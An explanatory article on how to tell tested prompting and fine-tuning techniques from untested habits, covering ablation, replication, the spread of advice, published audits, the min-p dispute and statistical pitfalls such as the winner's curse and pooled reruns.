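# Tested techniques and untested habits in prompting and fine-tuning language models

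## What separates a tested technique from a ritual?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People have two main ways to get a particular kind of answer from one. They can write a better prompt, the text they give the model to work from, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. There is a lot of advice about both, such as telling the model that it is an expert, showing it examples, asking it to think step by step, or using the newest training variant. Here, "rule" means any such piece of repeated advice, whether or not it works. Researchers have tested some of these rules in controlled experiments, while others have little support beyond habit.

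*Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological account of AI, uses "ritual prompting" for practices such as adding "please" to improve performance. It compares them to the cargo cults of Melanesia, where islanders after the Second World War built imitations of American military facilities in the hope that the cargo planes would return. From here on, "ritual" means a rule that people follow without a fair test that supports it on the models they use. The term is not a criticism of those people. Careful engineers follow rituals too, often for the sensible reason that keeping a harmless sentence takes less effort than testing it. Prompting is not inherently unscientific either. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) objects to its reputation as "dark magic" and points out that chain-of-thought prompting, where a user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, came from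 people trying out prompts.

### Where the rules apply

In most applications the prompt has at least two parts. The developer writes a system prompt, which *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) describes as a block of instructions that comes before the user's input and sets a persona, safety limits, an output format or a field of expertise. The user then types a message. In an example from *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, the system prompt describes the model as a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python, and the user asks how to sort a list of dictionaries.

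A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and a prompt doesn't change them. Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a pretrained model is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, so developers train it further.

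The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions and good answers to them, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Rules at this stage cover things like which examples to use and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

After that, developers often train the model on judgments of its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and the reinforcement learning, and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In another version of reinforcement learning,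 a program judges the answers, for instance by testing code the model wrote. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment.

A rule can apply to writing a prompt, fine-tuning on examples, or training on preferences or rewards. The logic of testing is the same in all three cases, but testing a training rule takes more computation because one has to train the model again. Testing a sentence in a prompt only requires asking the model the same questions again.

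### Taking one piece away

Suppose a teacher uses this prompt for a multiple-choice geography quiz: "You are an experienced geographer. Answer the question below. Consider every option. Reply with one letter only. This is very important to me." The model gets 150 of 200 questions right. The teacher deletes the last sentence of the prompt, changes nothing else, and asks the same questions again. This time the model gets 146 right.

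This is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference. The four-sentence prompt is the baseline, the version without the technique that the teacher uses for comparison.

Both prompts were tested on the same questions, so the teacher can check whether the sentence explains the four extra correct answers by comparing the results question by question. Suppose the model got 137 questions right with both prompts and 41 wrong with both. Of the other 22, it got 13 right only with the full prompt and 9 right only with the shorter one. If the sentence had no effect, each of these 22 results would be like a coin toss, and 22 tosses split 13 to 9 or more unevenly about half the time. The teacher therefore has no good evidence that the sentence helps. If the split were 18 to 4, a result at least that uneven would occur by chance only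 about once in 230 tries.

But the teacher has not shown that the sentence is useless either. With only 200 questions, the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of nearly seven. People often read "no significant difference" as "no difference", but this test is too small to support that conclusion.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of questions. In *Still Not There* (2025), researchers asked Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, to turn Sanskrit verse from the Mahābhārata into prose, using a prompt that contained five linguistic rules. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a text's wording matches a reference version. The model scored 9.96 with a bare description of the task and 19.58 with all five rules. When the researchers removed one rule at a time, every shortened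 prompt scored slightly higher than the full one, at 19.63 to 20.86. Compared with the bare description, the five rules together nearly doubled the score, but no single rule improved it when added to the other four. Both results can hold if the rules overlap, so that any four have about the same effect as all five. The gaps between the shortened prompts and the full one are small, and 0.05 of a BLEU point is surely noise, so it would be rash to conclude that each rule did harm.

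Removing part of a prompt does not always help. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) reports a similar ablation on five datasets, using prompts that an automatic optimizer had written segment by segment. Removing the role lowered scores by 0.029 on average, and removing the response format lowered them by 0.035. Removing a segment may well do more harm when an optimizer has fitted the segments to one another than when a person wrote the prompt.

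OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* now recommends ablation, advising developers to start from a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same evaluations. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut the amount of text processed by 41 to 66%. OpenAI warns that results will vary with the workload and calls the figures directional, which seems right, since a developer cannot tell from them which sentences to delete.

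Even a clean ablation covers only one set of questions and usually one or a few models. Replication means testing an earlier finding with new data or new models. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) distinguishes it from reproducibility, which means reanalyzing the original data. In June 2024, the researchers tried to replicate five published effects of prompt wording on six models, using 750 hand-checked questions, with the unmodified questions as the baseline. One of the five was re-reading, which puts the question to the model twice. It significantly improved results on the two Llama 3 models but on none of the others, including GPT-3.5, for which the original study had reported a gain. Such a failure does not prove the original study wrong, because the questions had changed and the effect may have been real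 but narrow.

### Five verdicts

Five verdicts describe results like these better than "works" and "does not work" do. The table illustrates the verdicts with invented results for an invented rule, "Tell the model to list the units of every quantity before it calculates."

| Verdict | Meaning | How the invented rule could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | It holds in fair tests | On current models from four companies, the sentence adds three to five points on science problems, and a second team finds the same with new problems |
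| Conditional | It holds only for stated models or tasks | The sentence adds six points on physics problems with small models, and nothing with large models or on chemistry |
| Expired | It once held but no longer does on current models | It added eight points in 2023; current models list the units without the request, and their scores are the same either way |
| Unsupported | Fair tests found no useful effect | Three teams run the comparison on thousands of problems, and the difference never exceeds half a point |
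| Untested | No fair test was found | Thousands of people share the sentence, along with one striking screenshot, and nobody has run the comparison |

"Untested" means that nobody knows whether a rule works. The rule in the last row, for example, might add ten points. "Unsupported" means that people tested a rule properly and found no worthwhile benefit. Someone who relies on an untested rule has a reason to run an experiment, while someone who relies on an unsupported one has a reason to drop it.

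In the 2024 evidence, re-reading helped only under some conditions. Anthropic likewise asks readers to treat any technique in its own advice that names a specific model as measured on that model, and to check it again before applying it to another.

An "expired" technique may once have worked. Models change, and a rule can go out of date because it was good enough for developers to build its effect into training. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard problems that require calculation. Today's models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also explains that old prompts often spell out too much of the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track.

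Some techniques stop working abruptly when a new model is released. Developers used to write the opening words of Claude's answer themselves, which is called prefilling, to force a format such as JSON (a strict layout for data that other programs can read) or to skip an introduction. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, a request that ends with a prefilled answer returns an error, though prefilling still works on earlier models.

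The instruction "be concise" is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to revisit it because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely by default. The instruction may well be unnecessary on that model now, but OpenAI offers no comparison of answers with and without it, so the cautious classification for now is "untested".

### Better in what way?

"It works" can mean at least three things. A rule may make answers more accurate, change their style or format (making them shorter, warmer or laid out as a program expects), or make them more consistent, so that the same question gets the same answer each time. A test of one of these effects is little evidence about the other two, but advice often fails to distinguish them. Anthropic's guide says that a few good examples "improve accuracy and consistency", which is two claims. It recommends persona prompts, which tell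 the model who it is, on the grounds that a role focuses the model's "behavior and tone". That is a claim about style, so an experiment that found no gain in accuracy would not refute it.

One change can improve one of these qualities and worsen another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested two models on 30 tasks of each of several kinds, with and without a set of generic rules in the prompt. With Qwen 2.5, the rules raised the number of answers that passed a strict JSON check from 4 to 22. But on questions that the model had to answer from supplied documents, with citations, the number that passed fell from 26 to 9. If Commey had tested only the JSON task, the rules would have looked like a clear improvement. With Llama 3, the same rules raised the citation score slightly, from 19 to 22. The numbers are rough because there were only 30 tasks of each kind and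 each was run once, and both models are old and small, but a fall from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to chance.

A technique can also raise a model's accuracy score by changing the format of its replies. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which researchers score models, count an answer as right only if it matches the expected text exactly. A model that replies with a paragraph where the scoring program expects "True" gets no credit, even if the paragraph reaches the right conclusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), researchers tested Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. Without a system prompt or worked examples, nearly all of its replies broke the required format. Adding examples brought more replies into line, and the accuracy score rose too. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to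 respond only with True or False, nearly every reply complied even without examples, and adding examples no longer made much difference to accuracy. Someone who tested examples only without that system prompt would have concluded that they made the model more accurate, when at least part of the gain came from replies that the scoring program could now read.

Consistency has to be tested separately, because asking each question once can't reveal it. Developers can usually set a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, but according to Anthropic's glossary, identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of 0. To find out whether a sentence in the prompt makes answers more consistent, one has to ask each question many times with the sentence and many times without it. More consistent answers aren't necessarily better, since a model that answered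 "B" to every question in a four-option quiz would be perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time.

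## How do these rules spread, and how many have been tested?

Most people encounter a prompting rule as advice, with no comparison to support it. Occasionally the advice can be traced from one source to the next, as on a page of jc-aiwiki, an anonymous wiki about AI, that lists where its contents came from. OpenAI published a prompting guide for GPT-5, an account called God of Prompt linked to it on X, and the wiki's editor bookmarked the post and wrote up the guide. The wiki is mainly about Anthropic's Claude, and the editor writes that several of OpenAI's patterns "transfer directly to Anthropic models".

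Rules also lose their caveats as they spread. OpenAI called its figures for leaner prompts directional. Within weeks, *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, repeated them. It warned that anyone whose AGENTS.md (the standing instructions a coding agent reads before starting) was still in the older style was "actively degrading" their results. But OpenAI had tested its own prompts on its own tasks, so its figures can't show how a particular reader's file affects results.

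Companies also turn their guides into courses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older documentation page, links to a GitHub tutorial on the concepts in the documentation and to a lighter spreadsheet version. Academic teaching material draws on the same guides. In *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026) combined research with guidance from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and state that the tutorial is not a benchmarking study. A source could qualify by having introduced a technique that people still use across model generations. They left out results that hold only for one model release or one provider. Both choices make sense for a tutorial meant to last, but the first favors techniques for staying in use, and the second excludes findings that a technique hurts performance on a particular model.

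Some rules now reach a prompt without anyone reading them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) introduces a command that trims a user's instruction files to fit the company's latest advice, and OpenAI lets Codex apply the changes recommended for GPT-5.6 across a whole project. Anthropic also supplies a block of instructions to copy word for word for agents that handle money or customer records, but tells developers to test it on their own tasks.

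The equivalent in fine-tuning is the default setting. Training software comes with values filled in for hyperparameters, the numbers, such as the learning rate, that someone has to choose before training starts. Hugging Face's widely used Trainer sets a learning rate of 0.00005 unless the user changes it. Projects also use values similar to one another's. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with a weight decay of 0.1 (a setting that keeps the weights small), and Meta used the same value for LLaMA in 2023. Meta may have copied it or arrived at it independently. Practitioners often say that projects copy hyperparameters from one another, which is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal.

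Other rules come from people's own experience. In *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026), six software researchers at a workshop described their prompting practices as largely informal and often learned by trial and error. With so few participants, this is weak evidence about the field. They considered it useful to tell a model what not to do, whereas Anthropic advises telling Claude what to do. Both rules may be right for different tasks, but neither came with a comparison.

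### What two audits counted

The closest thing to a count for prompting is *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, a meta-analysis by Do, Dinh and colleagues presented at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. They reviewed more than 150 papers and company blogs and sorted the advice into 21 properties of a prompt. These range from familiar rules, such as being polite, giving examples or promising a reward, to broader properties such as logical structure or respect for privacy. For each property, they counted the supporting papers in six groups of tasks: everyday chat, broad test suites, reasoning and question answering, text generation, language understanding, and a mixed group that includes safety and retrieval.

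That makes a grid of 126 cells, of which 56 are empty and another 38 contain a single paper. The properties with the most support are breaking a task into steps, giving the right amount of information and showing examples. Reasoning and question answering is the best-covered group of tasks. Three properties have no supporting paper in any cell: balancing facts with creativity, respecting societal norms, and being clear and direct. Being clear and direct is perhaps the most common prompting advice, and Do and colleagues cite Anthropic's guide as their example of it. An empty row doesn't make the advice wrong. Clarity is also hard to isolate in an ablation, because a clearer prompt usually contains different information too.

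The coverage of models is just as uneven. OpenAI's models, from Codex to GPT-4o, appear most often, followed by Meta's Llama and Google's older models.

A more serious weakness of the grid as a guide to what works is that it counts only papers in favor and leaves out studies that found no effect or harm. Politeness, for example, has support in all six groups of tasks. But Do and colleagues also ran their own test, starting from a prompt that already asked for a step-by-step answer and adding one thing at a time: the word "Please", a request to reflect on prior knowledge, a request to verify each step, or a promise of 100 dollars for every correct step. "Please" raised the score of Llama 3.1 on all four sets of questions, lowered that of Qwen 2.5 on three of the four, and lowered that of o3-mini on all four. Across the four sets, 14 of the 16 single additions lowered the score of o3-mini,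 a reasoning model that already reasons at length before it answers.

Most of these changes are small. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per set, so a shift of two or three points could easily be chance. A few changes are harder to attribute to chance. On school mathematics problems, promising money cut Qwen's score from 76.5 to 66, while asking the model to reflect raised the score to 90.

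A prompting rule's effect may depend on what the model saw in training, which would help explain why the same word can help one model and hurt another. Do and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 2,500 examples with "Please" added to every instruction. Adding "Please" to the test prompt then raised the model's average score from 71.5 to 78. For a second copy trained on the same examples without the word, the score rose less, from 72.4 to 75.1. These results are only suggestive because each version was trained only once.

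In another part of the same paper, the researchers used circulation as a stand-in for quality. To learn what good prompts have in common, they collected 969 prompts from research papers, datasets, chat logs and public collections such as Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. GPT-4o graded each prompt on the 21 properties, and the researchers used the correlations between these grades to make recommendations, such as improving clarity and logical structure together. They did not test in this analysis whether the prompts got better answers than others, and they leave open whether improving one property would improve another.

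For coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, graded the evidence practice by practice. There are four grades:

- **Strong:** a controlled comparison, or a similarly specific measurement, of the exact claim.
- **Directional:** support for a mechanism or for the direction of an effect, but not for the whole recommendation.
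- **Corroborating:** case reports and practitioners' accounts that make a claim plausible.
- **Null or conflicting:** results that failed to show the expected effect, or that limit another claim.

Jarmak started with 244 candidate practices and ended with a catalog of 206 records. The difference between these totals is not a failure rate, because the editing also split some practices and added others. Of the 206 records, 193 passed an admission test and 13 are leads for further research. A practice could pass with one scholarly source or two independent practitioner reports, and pages that repeated the same incident or claim counted as one report. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, the post on X and the wiki page would count as a single report.

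Jarmak also rechecked twelve items, ten of which were practices that rested on a single synthesis graded "strong", and lowered the grades of six. In those six cases, the source had shown that a danger existed, or established something close to the claim, but hadn't shown that the proposed remedy worked. For instance, an experiment showing that long prompts confuse a model doesn't show that a particular way of shortening them helps. Half is a large share, but the twelve items were chosen for their thin support, so we can't infer from them how often strong grades are wrong in general. Jarmak also made all the final decisions alone, without outside graders. In a separate ranking of 52 practices by urgency, Jarmak found almost no correlation (−0.004) between a practice's rank and whether it had any strong evidence.

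Neither audit is a random sample of the rules people follow, so we can't estimate from either what share of all rules has had a fair test. Do and colleagues started from published papers and company blogs, which favors rules that somebody thought worth writing up. Jarmak studied the reliability of coding agents and mostly left out the literature on prompting.

### The winter break

In late 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or leaving code for them to finish. OpenAI replied in early December that it had heard the complaints and had not updated the model since November 11. One explanation that spread on X was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. ChatGPT's system prompt contained the date, so the month could in principle have affected its answers.

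The developer Rob Lynch tested whether the date in a system prompt affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He gave the model the same programming task repeatedly, with the date set in either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. If the date had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in four million tries.

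This was better evidence than most viral claims have, because Lynch had a baseline, changed one thing and drew a large sample. Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, repeated the test and found no significant difference. However, going by Lynch's figures, a test with only 80 answers per month would miss the effect more than four times in ten.

Even if Lynch's difference was real, it was weak evidence for the story people told about it. He used one task and one model, and a shorter program isn't necessarily less complete. Two months are too few to show that the season matters, since any two dates might produce slightly different answers. A 5% difference in length also seems too small to explain complaints about unfinished code.

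In January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce the laziness, and interest faded. There appear to be no published tests of telling a current model that it is May. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to leave the current date out of the prompt because the model already has it.

### Popularity as evidence

The dispute over min-p sampling began with a much more formal claim. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a procedure called a sampler picks one. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 60%, min-p discards everything below 6%. If the model is unsure and its top token has only 5%, the cutoff falls to 0.5%, so many more tokens are kept. Min-p is meant to let users raise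 the temperature for more varied text without getting nonsense.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed the method in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and reported that it beat established samplers on both quality and diversity. They tested it with benchmarks, human raters and a language model as a judge. As evidence of community adoption, they cited about 49,000 GitHub repositories with a combined 1.1 million stars. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, and was selected for a talk there.

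Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined all four kinds of evidence. They found that the analysis of the human ratings had left out data and used statistical tests incorrectly. In their reanalysis, min-p was no better than the baselines on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. On the benchmarks, its advantage disappeared once they tried the same number of settings for each sampler. They found the judge results unclear and inconsistently reported, and the adoption figures unsubstantiated.

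In response, Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the adoption figures and ran a new human evaluation with a different implementation, task and scoring scheme. Their published paper still reports that people prefer min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues read the new ratings as further evidence that min-p does not beat the baselines.

On balance, the claim that min-p beats a properly tuned alternative is unsupported. Some of its popularity is real, since major libraries such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM offer it. But libraries include options so that people can try them, and a project that uses one of these libraries may never turn min-p on. An accurate count of users would show only that people had heard of the method and perhaps liked it. Advice about sampling no longer applies to some of the newest models. OpenAI, for example, tells developers who move to GPT-6.2 to remove the temperature and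 top-p settings from their requests.

### Rules that outlive their models

In *Most of What You Know About Prompting Is From 2023*, technology consultant Bryson (2026) admits that he spread outdated advice. He used to write prompts in capital letters with the word CRITICAL and give models seven-step reasoning plans. He writes that both habits backfire on current models. His evidence is Anthropic's documentation, and he acknowledges that the company is describing its own product.

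The companies' advice on capital letters has changed. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so an instruction like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" can make them use the tool too often. Anthropic suggests plain wording instead. OpenAI had already described capitals as generally unnecessary in its April 2025 guide to GPT-4.1, and for GPT-5.5 it reserves words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for rules that have no exceptions. Neither company published a comparison alongside these recommendations, and Anthropic's sample prompts still contain both MUST and NEVER. The advice is best read as a caution about particular models.

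Advice about step-by-step instructions has also changed with newer models. OpenAI reported that asking GPT-4.1, which was not a reasoning model, to plan explicitly raised its pass rate on a coding benchmark by 4%. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells developers to reduce or remove detailed process guidance unless the product requires a particular path. Anthropic now writes that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand, though it still recommends numbered steps when their order matters. Google's guide to Gemini 3, from late 2025, warned that the model might over-analyze the elaborate prompts people had written for older models. In *Prompt engineering*, OpenAI still says that its GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions than reasoning models do.

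Prefilled answers are the clearest example of outdated advice. Anthropic once said that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" Claude's performance, and its example used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current Claude models reject requests with prefilled answers, yet according to Bryson, half the tutorials online still teach the technique. Anyone who tries it gets an error immediately, but a sentence in capital letters produces no error when it stops helping or begins to do slight harm, which is probably a large part of why such sentences survive.

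Dismissed advice can also come back. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* noted that role definitions, which some had dismissed as outdated, were again at the top of OpenAI's suggested prompt structure.

### Private tests

Some of these rules may look like habit but rest on ablations that no outsider has seen. The companies that write the guides can run thousands of comparisons on their own models and have little reason to publish each one.

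Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models, and reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted instruction told the model to write no comments in code by default, and its replacement tells the model to match the surrounding code. In its general guide, Anthropic also reports a negative result for a single instruction. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly, without deliberating, did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above.

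Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from such reports. "No measurable loss" depends on how small a loss the evaluation could detect, and Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor the margin of error. As with OpenAI's figures for leaner prompts, readers can't tell which of the deleted sentences were useless. Anthropic's explanation is that many of the deleted rules had once protected users from the mistakes of weaker models, which, if true, would mean that newer models no longer need those rules.

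Readers also can't tell which recommendations in a guide have been tested. For web design with Claude 4, Anthropic offered the sample prompt "Don't hold back. Give it your all." This resembles the emotional appeals in EmotionPrompt, a technique researchers proposed in 2023. Someone at Anthropic may have compared hundreds of web pages made with and without those words, or may have just liked one result.

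Companies may have tested their advice privately, which is a reason to try it before a stranger's on the model it was written for. The companies also ask developers to test the advice themselves. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that its suggested prompts address behavior the company observed in GPT-6 Astra, and asks developers to evaluate them with their own model and workload. A private test at OpenAI would give much less support to the wiki's version of the GPT-5 advice, which is meant for Claude, unless OpenAI had run the test on Claude.

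## How can a useless trick look as if it works?

OpenAI and Anthropic both sensibly tell developers to test prompting advice on their own tasks, but a small or careless test can easily make a useless sentence look valuable. Suppose a developer has 50 questions, a model that gets 80% of such questions right on average, and a new prompt sentence that has no effect.

### Chance

The 50 questions are a sample of all the questions the developer could have asked, and a different 50 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

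A comparison involves two scores, each with its own error. If the developer tests the old and new prompts on separate sets of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference is 8 points. The two scores will then differ by 10 points or more about a quarter of the time, even though the sentence has no effect.

The formula itself becomes unreliable in small tests. If the model gets all 50 questions right, the standard error comes out as zero, as though the model could never make a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual error bars for large samples.)

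Testing both prompts on the same questions removes some of the noise, because neither prompt can get an easier set. Some of the remaining noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another try. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how far apart two models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. For two models that each solve about half the problems, the threshold is about 11 points if the analysis ignores that both faced the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

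Scores can vary widely between runs, even on well-known benchmarks. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. In that study, scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Jarmak also describes a test in which one setup led another by 0.054, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs of each setup, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

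Training methods add their own randomness. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two ways of compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Drawing a new sample changed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. In one of the eight, the methods ended up only 0.58 points apart, but 9.1% of the questions had gone from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. When this many answers change in both directions, a slightly different sample can reverse a small net difference.

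### Picking the winner

People rarely try just one sentence. If a developer tries eleven useless wordings and keeps the one that scores best, it will usually be the luckiest. The largest of eleven random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the winning wording will score on average about 9 points above its true value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives multipliers of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, or about 6 and 10 points here.

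In practice the developer would probably test all eleven wordings on the same 50 questions, which makes the problem smaller. Easy questions would raise all eleven scores together, so only luck that differs between wordings can help one of them win. If half of the variance comes from the questions, each wording has 4 points of error of its own, and the winner's expected excess falls from 9 points to about 6. Half is realistic, since Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, in *Sticks and Stones*, estimated the share at 51% in 28,000 trials with five recent models.

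EmotionPrompt's advertised relative gain of 115% similarly came from choosing the best emotional phrase. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the same study's results over all eleven phrases and all benchmarks, they calculated a gain of 2.58%.

Automatic prompt optimizers select prompts on a much larger scale. Typically, a model rewrites the prompt, a program scores each version on a fixed set of questions, and the best version becomes the starting point for the next round. Hu and Tang ran such loops with small Qwen models and also scored the prompts on 600 questions that the loops never used. When the loops used 16 questions to choose prompts, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the unused ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

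They found the same problem in the validation scores of GEPA, an established optimizer. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages by topic, GEPA appeared to improve the prompt by 18.8 points when it used 16 questions to choose a prompt. The real improvement was 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. On another sorting task, the apparent gain was 38.8 points and the real one was 19.2, so an optimizer can improve a prompt even when its score is inflated. GEPA's creators report results on separate test sets, so this criticism does not apply to their published gains.

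Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the problem with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. On average, the winning prompt's own score was 1 to 3 points above their reference value, and in 67 of 176 comparisons it led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the reference value comes from a mixture of the shortlisted prompts and part of the gap may be a real advantage of the best one.

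The usual remedy is to score the chosen prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt and to report how good it is. The model hasn't learned the old questions, since trying out prompts does not change its weights. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the bias on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

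### Counting repeats as new evidence

The developer might run the 50 questions ten times to get 500 answers. Putting n = 500 into the formula gives a standard error of only 1.8 points. But there are still only 50 questions, and if they happen to be unusually easy, they will be easy in all ten runs. If half of the variance comes from the questions, the true standard error is 4.2 points, and more runs could not bring it below 4.

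The correct method is to average the ten answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Statisticians call this clustering by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling all the answers because answers to the same question are not independent.

Pooling can also turn a chance difference between two prompts into an apparently solid result. In the teacher's geography quiz, the questions on which the two prompts differed split 13 to 9, which is well within chance. Suppose the teacher runs the quiz ten times at a low temperature and gets identical answers each time. The pooled split is 130 to 90, which would seem to occur by chance less than once in 100 tries, even though the reruns added no new evidence about the sentence. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that enough identical reruns can make the p-value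 (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) as small as one likes.

Repeating questions is still worthwhile, because it reduces the noise in the model's answers. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two thirds. In fall 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of AIME25, a mathematics competition, ten times per model. This gives a steadier score on those 30 problems, but it can't show how the model would do on a different 30.

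Questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error of a model's score was 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 when every question was treated as independent. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), standard errors corrected this way, called clustered standard errors, are still too small when there are few clusters, and some benchmarks draw all their problems from 2 to 10 sources.

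### An untuned baseline

Researchers tend to spend more time on the method they are proposing than on the baseline they compare it with. If they try eleven versions of a new prompt and one version of the old, the best of the eleven will lead by about 6 points on average in the 50-question test, even if all twelve are equally good. That lead is luck and would disappear on fresh questions. But trying many versions can also produce real improvements unrelated to the new technique, such as a clearer description of the task. Those improvements remain on fresh questions and will be credited to the new technique unless someone has put the same effort into the baseline.

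The best measurements of this problem come from pretraining. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training text. The standard one is AdamW, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that several of these papers used an AdamW baseline with settings from OpenAI's 2020 recipe for GPT-3. When they changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a model with 100 million weights trained up to twice as fast with AdamW, which is as large a gain as most of the new optimizers were supposed to give.

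Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. The best alternatives were still faster than AdamW, but the speedup was at most 1.4 times, much smaller than advertised, and it fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. It might be smaller still on the far larger models that companies train.

Giving both methods the same settings can also be unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, one of the alternatives, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one. Comparisons of LoRA variants have the same problem, because their results often depend on how the learning rate was tuned.

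The choice of baseline can affect the reported improvement more than the new method does. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which covers agents that speed up the software for running language models, reports a program that was 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but 2.03 times as fast as the reasonable version that the agent had improved.

### Errors in the scoring

In most large tests, a program rather than the developer judges the answers, by extracting the final answer from the model's reply and comparing it with a reference answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accept are correct, but on average they recognize only 86 to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they recognize only 35 to 58%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most wrong rejections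 to differences in language, formatting and notation, as when a model writes a unit in words and the reference answer has only a number.

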